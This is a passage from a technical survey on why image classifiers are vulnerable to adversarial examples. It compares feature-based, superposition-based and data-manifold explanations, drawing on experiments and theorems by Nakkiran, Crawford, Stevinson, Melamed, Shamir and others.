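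Whether this makes the features unreal depends on the definition. Li and colleagues call a feature truly useful only if it helps under every method, and score it by its worst result. The corner pixel that separates cats from dogs in the earlier example predicts the label perfectly, but a network that fills in hidden patches would gain almost nothing by learning it, so it is not truly useful by their definition. A classifier that ignores the pixel still loses information about the label. The tradeoff between accuracy and robustness in classification depends on whether features predict the label, and the results of Li and colleagues are not evidence that non-robust features fail to do so.

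The kinds of training are also not completely separate. When Li and colleagues made adversarial examples with the contrastive loss, a classifier's accuracy fell only from 78.51% to 70.31%. Removing the random image changes and an extra layer from the attack lowered accuracy to 59.76%. A simpler attack, which pushed the internal signals away from their original values, lowered it to 33.20%, and an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%.

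*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that perturbations made to fool a neural network also transfer to classifiers that use hand-designed summaries of edge directions instead of learned features. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations lowered these classifiers' accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value. The classifiers still learned from labels, so this does not contradict Li and colleagues, but it suggests that the perturbations affect more than the quirks of deep networks. A comparison with random noise of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from shared features.

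The second objection from Li and colleagues is that networks trained on the "robust" set largely fail under AutoAttack. The first version of their paper reported robust accuracy of 3.65% at ℓ2 0.5 and 0.54% at ℓ∞ 4/255, which they later revised to 18.93% and about 12%. Robust accuracy depends heavily on whether the training images are randomly flipped and cropped. Compared with using neither, using both raised robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.5 from 8.24% to 19.49%, but raised standard accuracy only from 77.82% to 81.79%.

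When trained on "robust" data, the methods without labels had a robust accuracy between 0.23% and 2.73% at ℓ∞ 4/255, about the same as when trained on natural images. This is good evidence that vulnerability depends on the training method as well as the data, a point Engstrom and colleagues had never denied.

### Fragile parts of visible patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features are small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A slight change to the image can erase such a detail, and the change looks like noise by itself, even though the detail belongs to the visible animal. They call this link between robust and non-robust features entanglement, and contrast it with dataset artefacts that have nothing to do with the visible object.

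To test the idea, they trained networks on random-target and fixed-target sets, so that the networks would rely on non-robust features. They then rebuilt the test images through an adversarially trained network, using the method that produced the "robust" training set. Only robust features should predict the label in the rebuilt images. A network that had learned nothing but unrelated artefacts should do no better than guessing on them, and one trained with fixed targets should do worse, because any robust features it had learned would point to the wrong class. ImageNet-9, a nine-class version of ImageNet, served as a second dataset:

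| Training set | Natural test images | Rebuilt, ℓ2 ε = 1/4 | Rebuilt, ε = 1/2 | Rebuilt, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random targets | 46.8% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed targets | 21.9% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random targets | 49.2% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, fixed targets | 38.3% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

Here ε is the budget used to train the network that rebuilt the images. Every score is above chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on ImageNet-9. The fixed-target scores on CIFAR-10 exceed chance by only three or four points, and the same network's 21.9% on natural images is half of what Ilyas and colleagues found. The case for entanglement is stronger on ImageNet-9. On both datasets, it depends on the assumption that the rebuilding added no fragile patterns, which is hard to check.

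Springer and colleagues also tested how much networks have in common. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 test images rebuilt by another ordinary network, and 79.9% when the rebuilding network had been adversarially trained with a very small budget of 1/16. They infer that networks share robust features more than non-robust ones, because many small details can identify a dog equally well and two networks may learn different ones. Part of the gap may instead arise because images rebuilt through an ordinary network still look like the random pictures they started from. But Springer and colleagues also found that adversarial examples aimed at a particular wrong class transferred far better when made with a slightly robust network than with an ordinary one, which supports their inference. If ordinary networks do learn different details, a perturbation that fools only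 one of them might still exploit a real feature of the data.

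## Are some adversarial examples only faults of one network?

An attack follows the gradient of one network, which may point towards a real pattern of the target class, a weakness that only this network has, or a mix of both. Nakkiran gives the example of an attack that makes a network classify a picture of a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the attack may tint the picture slightly blue, and a new network could learn from the tint that blue is associated with planes.

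To remove such patterns, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Each step of the modified attack lowers

L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true label),

where f is the attacked network and f₁, …, f₁₀ are the others. A blue tint would push the other ten towards "plane" and raise the second term, so the attack has to find a change that affects f alone.

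Nakkiran then checked whether these examples fool a newly trained network, and repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which a network trains on altered images that carry the label of the next class in the list:

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Draws the same wrong answer from a new network | Accuracy after training on the examples, true labels | The same, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
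| Ordinary, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on the non-transferring examples learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels, and learned almost nothing that helps on natural images. The modified attack also succeeded nearly every time within the usual ℓ∞ bound, so a small change to almost any image can exploit a weakness peculiar to one network. Ordinary attacks mostly find perturbations that are not specific to one network. Nakkiran concludes that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on the method used to find them.

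Besides keeping target patterns out, the second term rewards any change that makes the other networks surer of the true class. The attack could therefore add faint signs of a dog to a dog image labelled "frog", which would also lower the scores on true labels. With random targets, such signs would be unrelated to the new labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues ran that version in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their network scored 11.3%, about the same as guessing, so the non-transferring examples do seem to contain nothing useful.

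In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result as compatible with their main claim and pointed out that a network trained on their own fixed-target set follows the perturbations more than the shapes. Nakkiran's ordinary ℓ∞ attack gave the opposite result, 23.7% against 40.4%, so the balance evidently depends on the details of the attack.

### Fragile networks from robust data

Nakkiran also built a dataset that has no fragile features under any reasonable definition. Every image is either all black (pixel value −1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel, and one label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier can tell black from white even after an attacker has moved every pixel by 0.9. But after a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image.

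The wrong labels make the network vulnerable to adversarial examples. Early in training, the network finds the obvious boundary, and it is robust if training stops after one pass through the data. With further training, it also fits the wrong labels. It has to use pixel noise to separate a white square labelled "black" from its correctly labelled neighbours, so its output must change sharply over tiny distances. The vulnerability disappears if either the pixel noise or the wrong labels are removed.

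This is a deliberate case of the overfitting that Tanay and Griffin blamed for strong adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues called it a neat demonstration of something already shown to be possible in theory. The example doesn't show how much of the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers comes from such overfitting, since it needs many wrong labels and a network that memorises them.

### Measuring the share of each kind

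Crawford and colleagues tried to measure that share. They define an adversarial bug as an adversarial example that neither adds nor removes features of the data. To find bugs, they train four more networks with the same design and training method as the attacked one but different random starting weights, and average the four networks' outputs. Each adversarial example then gets the score

JS(output for the natural image, output for the altered image) / average JS between natural images of the two classes,

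where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. A score near 1 means that, to the other networks, the altered dog differs from the original as much as a real frog does. A score near 0 means that they hardly noticed the change.

The scale is stricter than it looks, because an example can score above even the loosest cut-off that Crawford and colleagues use, 0.10, when every other network still gives the right answer. Suppose the four networks are on average 99% sure of any natural dog or frog, and an attack lowers their confidence in a dog from 99% to 90%. If the distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as is usual, the score is about 0.19.

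One test applied the random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes from training to both kinds of example. A real feature should survive these alterations, because training with them favours features that do. Examples from an ordinary attack at 16/255 kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Bugs, the examples built not to transfer, were much more fragile. They kept the target label only 3.9% of the time and went back to the label of the source image 85.7% of the time.

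The next table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, with the network's robust accuracy in brackets. All the attacks were 100-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget:

| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Ordinary training on a "robust" set | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% (66.5%) | 27.8% (79.1%) | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% (3.7%) | 16.2% (7.5%) | 40.3% (42.2%) | – |
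| 5/255 | 14.5% (0.7%) | 3.8% (0.7%) | 30.9% (9.3%) | 42.8% (78.8%) |
| 8/255 | 0.2% (0.7%) | 0.2% (0.6%) | 9.6% (2.0%) | 36.6% (61.6%) |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5% (14.2%) |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5% (1.4%) |

Against an ordinary network, weak PGD attacks rely heavily on bugs, while PGD attacks at the usual budget hardly use them. This pattern describes only the examples PGD produces. At 8/255, Nakkiran could find a non-transferring example for almost every image, while ordinary PGD produced almost none. PGD keeps pushing towards the target until it has used its budget, and Crawford and colleagues suggest that features dominate its gradient because they shaped the network throughout training. An attacker who couldn't use features could still use bugs.

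Adversarial training raises the perturbation budget that either kind of attack needs. Crawford and colleagues describe adversarially trained networks as strikingly resistant to bugs, which is fair in that few attacks of any kind succeed on them at small budgets. But over a third of the attacks that do succeed at a budget of 8/255 are still bugs by their measure. On a second dataset, photographs of house numbers, the share was 9.4%.

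Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, trains a network to keep its loss low under small changes to its weights rather than to the image. Other researchers had noticed that SAM gives some robustness to weak attacks without lowering standard accuracy, and proposed that it leads networks to more robust features. Crawford and colleagues found instead that it mostly removes bugs. To see whether the features had changed, they measured the smallest perturbation that fools the attacked network when the attack follows the gradients of the other four. Its average ℓ2 length was 0.38 for the ordinary network, 0.38 with SAM and 1.61 with adversarial training. So SAM reduced bugs but left the features as fragile as before, which suggests that the two have different causes.

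The column for the "robust" set helps explain the poor AutoAttack results that Li and colleagues found after ordinary training on filtered images. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. Bugs seem to explain little of this gap, because only 9.6% of the successful attacks at that budget scored below 0.10. A larger share would have suggested that the filtered images taught robust features but didn't protect against accidents of training. Crawford and colleagues then used the new network to filter images, and the results looked like those from an ordinary network. They conclude that the "robust" images still contain non-robust features. This fits the proposal by Springer and colleagues that visible patterns are made up of many fragile details, which ordinary training can pick out again.

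All of this relies on agreement among networks to identify features of the data, which can go wrong in two ways. If networks learn different details of the same animal, an attack on a real feature may fool only one of them and count as a bug. Five networks with the same design, data and training could also share a fault that has nothing to do with natural images, and an attack on it would count as using a feature. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum, and that their assumption may not hold where repeated training runs differ a lot in performance. Their checks compare ordinary attacks with examples built not to transfer, so they provide little evidence about the many scores in between.

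### Features that share neurons

The way networks store features may be one fault they share. Two neurons have room for only two features at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that one feature partly activates the others. Networks can still work well if features are sparse, because sparse features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere.

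Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, work through small cases with three classes and two neurons. Suppose that c, d and f are the amounts of evidence for cat, dog and frog in a picture. The network stores cat in the direction (1, 0), dog in (0, 1) and frog in (−0.71, 0.71), so the two neurons hold c − 0.71f and d + 0.71f. Reading each class back along its own direction gives these scores:

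- cat: c − 0.71f
- dog: d + 0.71f
- frog: f − 0.71c + 0.71d

A natural cat, with c = 1 and no other evidence, scores 1 for cat, 0 for dog and −0.71 for frog. Pure dogs and pure frogs are also classified correctly, so two neurons are enough for three classes.

An attacker can now change the cat's evidence to c = 0.75, d = 0.25 and f = 0.35, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.5. The cat score is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and the dog score is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A slightly larger perturbation in the same direction makes the network answer "dog", although the evidence still favours cat by about three to one. Half of the shift came from frog evidence, which should not affect the choice between cat and dog. If the network had a third neuron and stored the classes separately, the attacker would need a perturbation of length 0.71, which would make the picture contain as much dog as cat.

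The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their crowding. If the frog direction were (0.71, 0.71), frog evidence would raise the cat and dog scores equally, so it would not help an attack from cat to dog.

Elhage and colleagues used larger toy networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. With superposition, the weights that recover one feature look like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) instead of (1, 0, 0, 0, …). Each ε is harmless by itself, but an attacker can nudge all the other features at once, each in the harmful direction. As superposition increased, vulnerability rose more than threefold and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More data might not help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data, whereas the network in Nakkiran's squares example overfits. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability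 of real networks comes from superposition.

### How far the toy results go

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) makes the bolder claim that adversarial examples come from superposition. Its toy networks store 100 features in 20 neurons. Making the features sparser increased superposition and also vulnerability, except for a dip in vulnerability where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced both, and interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones. But the robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so robustness depends on more than the number of features per dimension, perhaps also on how the features are arranged.

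The toy classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues pick the class with the most evidence after squeezing the input through a few neurons. Since the researchers set the rule, they can check that an attack has left the true class unchanged. The best small perturbation for raising a target class over a source class is proportional to

Wₑᵀ (w_target − w_source),

where Wₑ holds the weights leading into the squeezed layer and the w's are the directions along which the network reads the classes. The perturbations that PGD found matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. With as many neurons as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at all.

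These networks also suggest another reason why attacks transfer. When classes occurred independently in the training data, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain classes tended to occur together, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Attacks can therefore transfer because networks have the same storage problem, but the method of Crawford and colleagues would count such attacks as using features of the data.

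For real images, Stevinson and colleagues squeezed the last layer of a vision transformer for CIFAR-10 to between 2 and 10 neurons. They compared how strongly each attack pushed the scores of the eight classes that were neither source nor target with the pushes that the overlaps among class directions predict:

| Neurons before the final layer | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation of predicted and actual pushes | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 2/255 |
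|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations are high where superposition is strong, but this is partly due to the small number of neurons. With two neurons, all ten class scores depend on only two numbers, so an attack that raises one class over another has little freedom in how it changes the rest. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that a formula for the attack does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

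The last column is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Going from two neurons to ten removed most of the overlap, yet robust accuracy rose by only about two points. As a share of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, it fell from about 20% to 15%. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images, however, rose from 50.2% to 77.2%. Stevinson and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity, which seems right. But the figures also show that a network can be very vulnerable with little superposition in its final layer. Interference in earlier layers may be responsible, though this experiment did not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

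The evidence for complete networks is only indirect. Nobody can list the features in a ResNet-18, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's signals from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained ResNet-18s than on ordinary ones, and Gorton and Lewis infer that the robust networks have less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but robust networks might instead have simpler signals that vary in fewer directions, which would be easier to rebuild however the network stores its features. They also found that PGD increased the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by disturbing many features at once, though other kinds of unusual input might have the same effect.

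*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result with a different measure. It also uses sparse autoencoders, but computes an effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread across them. If 50 features are equally active, the number is 50, and it drops if a few of them dominate. On hard tasks or in narrow networks, adversarial training reduced this number, by up to 60% with ten classes. On easy tasks or in wide networks, it increased the number. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers. These increases count against the simple version of the hypothesis, in which robustness always requires less superposition. However, both measures depend on how well the autoencoders recover a network's features, so neither result settles the matter.

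### Rival explanation or missing piece?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect superposition to the feature account. The toy network again has 100 features and 20 neurons, but 30 of the features are strong, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 are weak, with values multiplied by 0.2. The weak ones stand for non-robust features. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped all 70 weak features and kept all 30 strong ones. An ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi argues that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to store and so reduces superposition.

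The match is exact, but the set-up nearly guarantees it. The attack's length was a tenth of the average input's, or about 0.9 at the highest sparsity. That is enough to erase or fake a weak feature, which never exceeds 0.2, but too small to erase an active strong feature, which is at least 5.4. The network also only reconstructs its input, without labels, so "non-robust" here means faint, and Elimadi describes the correspondence with the definition of Ilyas and colleagues as an approximation. The experiment shows that the proposed chain of causes can occur, but no one has tested whether it does in an image classifier.

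Gorton and Lewis think superposition could explain everything, including the relabelling experiments. They suggest that an attack slightly activates many useful features, and a new network learns from them. The three-class example partly supports this. A new network that learned to reproduce the old one's scores would classify every natural cat, dog and frog correctly, even though the attacks it learned from used frog evidence to turn cats into dogs. A successful relabelling experiment therefore cannot show whether the fragility came from the data or from how the old network stored its features.

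The definition of a non-robust feature does not separate them either, because any function of the image counts as a feature. The network's own cat score, c − 0.71f, therefore counts, even though it includes evidence about frogs. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. They regard their account as complementary to the others. This is probably the better reading, because the feature account describes which patterns predict the label, while superposition describes what happens when a network packs those patterns together.

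The difference matters for the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. In the three-class example, adding a third neuron removes the vulnerability without reducing accuracy. In the earlier example with two Gaussian coordinates, extra neurons would not help, because the attacker can reverse the more reliable coordinate. Gorton and Lewis expect a tradeoff even if superposition is the only cause of adversarial examples, since a network without superposition can represent fewer features. But that tradeoff would apply to networks of a given size, and a larger network could avoid it. To find out how much of the tradeoff is of this kind, researchers would need to reduce superposition directly in a real network and then measure its robustness, which Gorton and Lewis could not do.

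## Do ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold?

In the experiments that have measured it, ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold at nearly a right angle. But a small random change to an image does too, so the angle alone explains little. The more important questions are why networks are so sensitive in those directions and whether that sensitivity is related to the labels.

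### Directions that training hardly controls

In a linear classifier, each training example changes a weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies, which is why training never corrected the weight on the mid-grey corner pixel in the earlier example. If an input varies only slightly, its weight has little effect on the loss, so training may leave that weight large or use it to fit a few difficult examples.

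Tanay and Griffin call the result boundary tilting. Suppose that each image has just two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and that all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, with cats at x₁ = 1 and dogs at x₁ = −1. The upright boundary x₁ = 0 separates them, and an attacker has to move a cat by a full unit to reach it, which is halfway to being a dog. Now tilt the boundary to x₁ + 10x₂ = 0. It still crosses the line of data at x₁ = 0, so it classifies every cat and dog correctly. But the distance from the cat at (1, 0) to the boundary is now only

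1 / √(1² + 10²) ≈ 0.0995,

and the nearest point on the boundary is (0.990, −0.099). The attacker moves the cat 0.099 off the line and about 0.01 along it, and any slightly longer step makes the classifier answer "dog". Tilting the boundary further brings it as close to the data as one likes without a single error on the data.

In 3,072 dimensions, random noise would have to be about 55 times as long as the attack to cross such a boundary, because a random step typically moves only about 1/55 of its length in any given direction.

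Real data rarely have exactly zero variance in a direction, so Tanay and Griffin worked out a case with variance 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁶ in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

They then looked for tilting in support vector machines, linear classifiers that try to leave a wide gap between two classes, trained to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. With strong regularisation, the boundary was within 5° of the one that classifies a digit by whether it is closer to the average 3 or the average 7. With weak regularisation, the angle between the two boundaries grew to about 83°, the training error approached zero and the test error rose. The boundary had tilted along directions in which the training images vary little, but never along directions in which they don't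 vary at all, because tilting along those cannot help to fit the images.

Another of their experiments shows that standard accuracy is a poor guide to this. They rescaled the digits so that every direction had the same variance, which also magnified tiny rounding errors in directions that should have had no variance. The classifier got only 1.5% of test digits wrong, yet a perturbation with a length of about 10⁻¹⁸ could change its prediction.

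### What a theorem says about unused directions

A neural network starts from random weights, so it can be sensitive even in completely flat directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved this for a network with one hidden layer,

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x),

where the sign of N(x) gives the class. Training adjusts the vectors wᵢ and leaves the output weights uᵢ fixed. The data fill a flat subspace of dimension d − ℓ inside a space of dimension d, so ℓ directions are unused.

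Each update to wᵢ is a multiple of a training input, and every training input lies in the subspace. The part of wᵢ that points out of the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value, however long training lasts. If k of the m hidden neurons are on for an input, then with high probability the gradient of N out of the subspace has a length of at least

√( kℓ / (2md) ).

Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. If the images lay exactly in the subspace spanned by those directions and half the neurons were on, the bound would be 0.48. A step of length 1 out of the subspace could change the score by about half a point. For comparison, an image with pixel values of size 1 has a length of about 55.

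A steep gradient may flatten out before the answer changes, so a second theorem constructs an adversarial perturbation. Each neuron's weight vector has an untrained part. The perturbation that lowers the score adds these parts for all neurons with a negative output weight and subtracts them for all neurons with a positive one. In high dimensions these random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the perturbation raises the input to each negative neuron and lowers the input to each positive one. Its direction depends only on the starting weights. The same direction works for every input of a class, and its reverse works for the other class.

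The second theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows only about eight hidden neurons for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limit of their proof technique. The guaranteed perturbation is also not small at that input size. If a quarter of the neurons are on and push the output in the right direction, the bound on the perturbation is about 47 times the score, so the theorem is strong only for much larger inputs.

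The mechanism suggests two simple remedies, both of which make the unused parts of the weights small. One is to start with smaller weights, and the other is to add a penalty that shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network, using MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Unrestricted attacks and attacks out of the subspace then needed larger perturbations, while attacks within the subspace were hardly affected. Removing weights in a truly flat direction improves robustness without reducing accuracy, because those weights don't affect how the network classifies natural images. Melamed and colleagues leave open whether anything similar holds when the manifold is curved.

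### The space around the manifold

Even without leftover weights, a classifier has to be correct over far more space near the manifold than on it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, describe this space as a tube containing every point within ε of the manifold. A classifier that is correct on the whole manifold can still be wrong in most of the tube. They emphasise the codimension, which is the dimension of the input space minus that of the manifold, because each extra dimension gives the attacker another direction in which to leave the manifold.

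Adversarial training covers only a ball of radius ε around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the share of the tube (all points within ε of the data manifold) that these balls fill approaches zero as the codimension grows. For a flat two-dimensional sheet with training points on a grid just close enough for the balls to cover the sheet, their upper bound on this share is π/d, where d is the dimension of the surrounding space. That is 3% in 100 dimensions and 0.1% in 3,072. The share is small because almost all of a high-dimensional tube lies near its outer edge, which each ball reaches only directly above its centre.

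A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point avoids this problem, because a point far above the sheet still has its nearest neighbour below it. In a constructed example with two parallel sheets of dimension k, this classifier needs at least 2^(k/2) times fewer training points (about 1,000 times for k = 20) than a method that guarantees correct answers only inside the balls.

The comparison understates how well adversarial training works, because it assumes that a network may do anything outside the balls. In practice, adversarially trained networks resist many attacks on images outside their training set. The argument helps explain why robustness takes more data than accuracy, but it does not show that networks make errors in the uncovered part of the tube.

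High codimension alone is also not enough to make a classifier fragile. Tanay and Griffin enlarged their digit images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation and added slight noise. This increased the number of dimensions more than 50-fold, and almost all the new ones were off the manifold. Yet the perturbations that fooled a linear classifier were just as visible as before. Regularisation tends to keep a linear classifier's weights small in the new directions.

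### Measuring the departure

To measure how far adversarial examples are from the manifold, Stutz and colleagues needed a dataset whose manifold was known. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations, shears and changes of scale, so every image on the manifold is defined by a known letter, font and set of transformations. For each adversarial example, they kept the letter and font fixed and searched for the transformations that produce the image closest to it.

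The nearest image on the manifold was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. This means the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold. If a sizeable part of it had run along the manifold, a point further along the manifold would have been nearer than the original image.

EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, has no recipe for generating its images, so Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold near each test image by the flat space through the image and its 50 nearest neighbours. For 3,837 adversarial examples, the distance from this space was again about the length of the perturbation.

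These results are good evidence that the altered images leave the manifold, but poor evidence that the network is especially sensitive to perpendicular directions, because even camera noise would be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. Both kinds of image have 784 pixels, so a random perturbation has on average only 50/784 of its squared length within a 50-dimensional space, and its distance from that space is about 97% of its length. For the letters, where six numbers describe the transformation, the figure is above 99%. The search on the letters also excluded other letters, so it could not detect a perturbation that moved an A slightly towards the manifold of Bs.

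### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that networks normally tilt their decision boundaries. The manifold can be pictured as a horizontal sheet in the middle of a room, with patches of cats and patches of dogs on it. In a small network trained on data of this kind, the boundary was another nearly horizontal sheet very close to the data, rather than the upright walls one might expect between the patches. It dipped just below each patch of one class and rose just above each patch of the other.

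According to the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. The decision boundary first moves quickly to lie close to the image manifold (clinging), then more slowly develops shallow bulges that put each training image on the correct side (dimpling). Large gradients perpendicular to the manifold make dimpling easy, because a very shallow dimple is enough to change the network's confidence. These gradients also allow a short step perpendicular to the manifold to cross the boundary. This perturbation looks like noise because it is perpendicular to the direction of real images of the other class.

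For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. This is consistent with the two phases, but also with many other accounts of training.

In Shamir and colleagues' account, adversarial training deepens the dimples. The boundary then has to turn more sharply between neighbouring images and may miss small clusters, which lowers standard accuracy. On this view, accuracy falls because the more complicated boundary is harder to fit, not because information about the label is lost. Once the dimples are deep, an attacker can do about as well by moving along the manifold as by leaving it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) similarly conjectures, based on boundary tilting, that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance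 directions and so keeps adversarial examples closer to the manifold.

The main evidence from real images is less favourable to the model than it first appears. Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it. They then measured how much of each ℓ2 perturbation lay along the manifold, and how much longer a perturbation had to be when they kept the attack on it. The shares in this table follow from the ratios they report:

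| Data | Manifold dimensions | Share of the perturbation's length along the manifold | The same for a random vector | Length of an on-manifold attack relative to an ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 27% | 14% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 18% | 20% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 18% | 15% | 5.7 times |

Per direction, these networks are about as sensitive along the manifold as off it, and on MNIST they are more sensitive along it. The third column is slightly below the fourth on CIFAR-10 and above it on the other two datasets. It should be well below the fourth if networks developed especially large gradients off the manifold. Attacks mostly leave the manifold because most directions lead off it.

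The last column adds little to this, because it can be roughly predicted from the shares. If a classifier is linear near the image, the length of an attack restricted to certain directions is the ordinary attack's length divided by the share of that attack in those directions. That gives 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, close to what Shamir and colleagues measured. The approximation of the manifold is rough. The autoencoder's version of a CIFAR-10 image was on average 7.88 away from the original, while an ordinary attack needed a perturbation of about 0.30.

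Salvatore and colleagues object more generally to explanations based on leaving the manifold, because adversarial examples also exist on it. Shamir and colleagues say the main thing they cannot explain is why adversarial examples transfer between networks. They hope the reason is that the networks' decision boundaries all lie close to the same manifold, which would give the networks similar weaknesses.

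### The relabelling experiments as geometry

The dimpled model also offers a different reading of the relabelling experiments, in which a network trained on attacked images with wrong labels went on to classify natural images correctly. With two classes, and "cat" as the answer above the boundary, it works like this:

1. The first network's boundary passes a distance ε below each cat and ε above each dog.
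2. The attack pushes each cat down by 2ε, where the network answers "dog", and each dog up by 2ε, where it answers "cat".
3. A second network trains on the shifted images with those answers as labels. Its boundary first clings to the shifted images, then bends back by ε to put each one on the correct side.
4. The new boundary now lies ε below the original position of each cat and ε above that of each dog, just like the old one. Natural cats are above it and natural dogs below it.

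Step 3 is the weak point. A perfectly flat boundary at the original height of the data would also separate the shifted images, with twice the margin. Natural cats and dogs would lie exactly on that boundary, so the second network could do no better than chance on them. The labels don't favor adding the dimples either, since everything that looks like a cat in the second network's training set is labelled "dog". The explanation depends entirely on the boundary first clinging to the shifted images, and the small-scale demonstrations of clinging did not use relabelled data.

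Nakkiran's non-transferring examples are also hard to explain with the dimpled model. They cross the first network's boundary just as ordinary adversarial examples do, so under this model a second network should learn the old boundary from them too. In the experiment, the second network learned almost nothing about natural images. The dimpled model could fit this result if different perturbations left the manifold in different directions, but that would leave unexplained what makes some directions informative.

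### How large is the region a network calls "cat"?

The work so far concerns images near natural ones. Salvatore and colleagues instead consider all possible images and ask which ones a network confidently assigns to a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%.

To sample it, they start from an image of pure static, with every colour value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, keep the values within the valid range, and stop as soon as the probability passes 90%. From many such samples they compute the participation ratio,

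(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances along the principal directions of variation. Ten equal variances and no others give a ratio of 10, and one variance that dwarfs the rest gives a ratio near 1.

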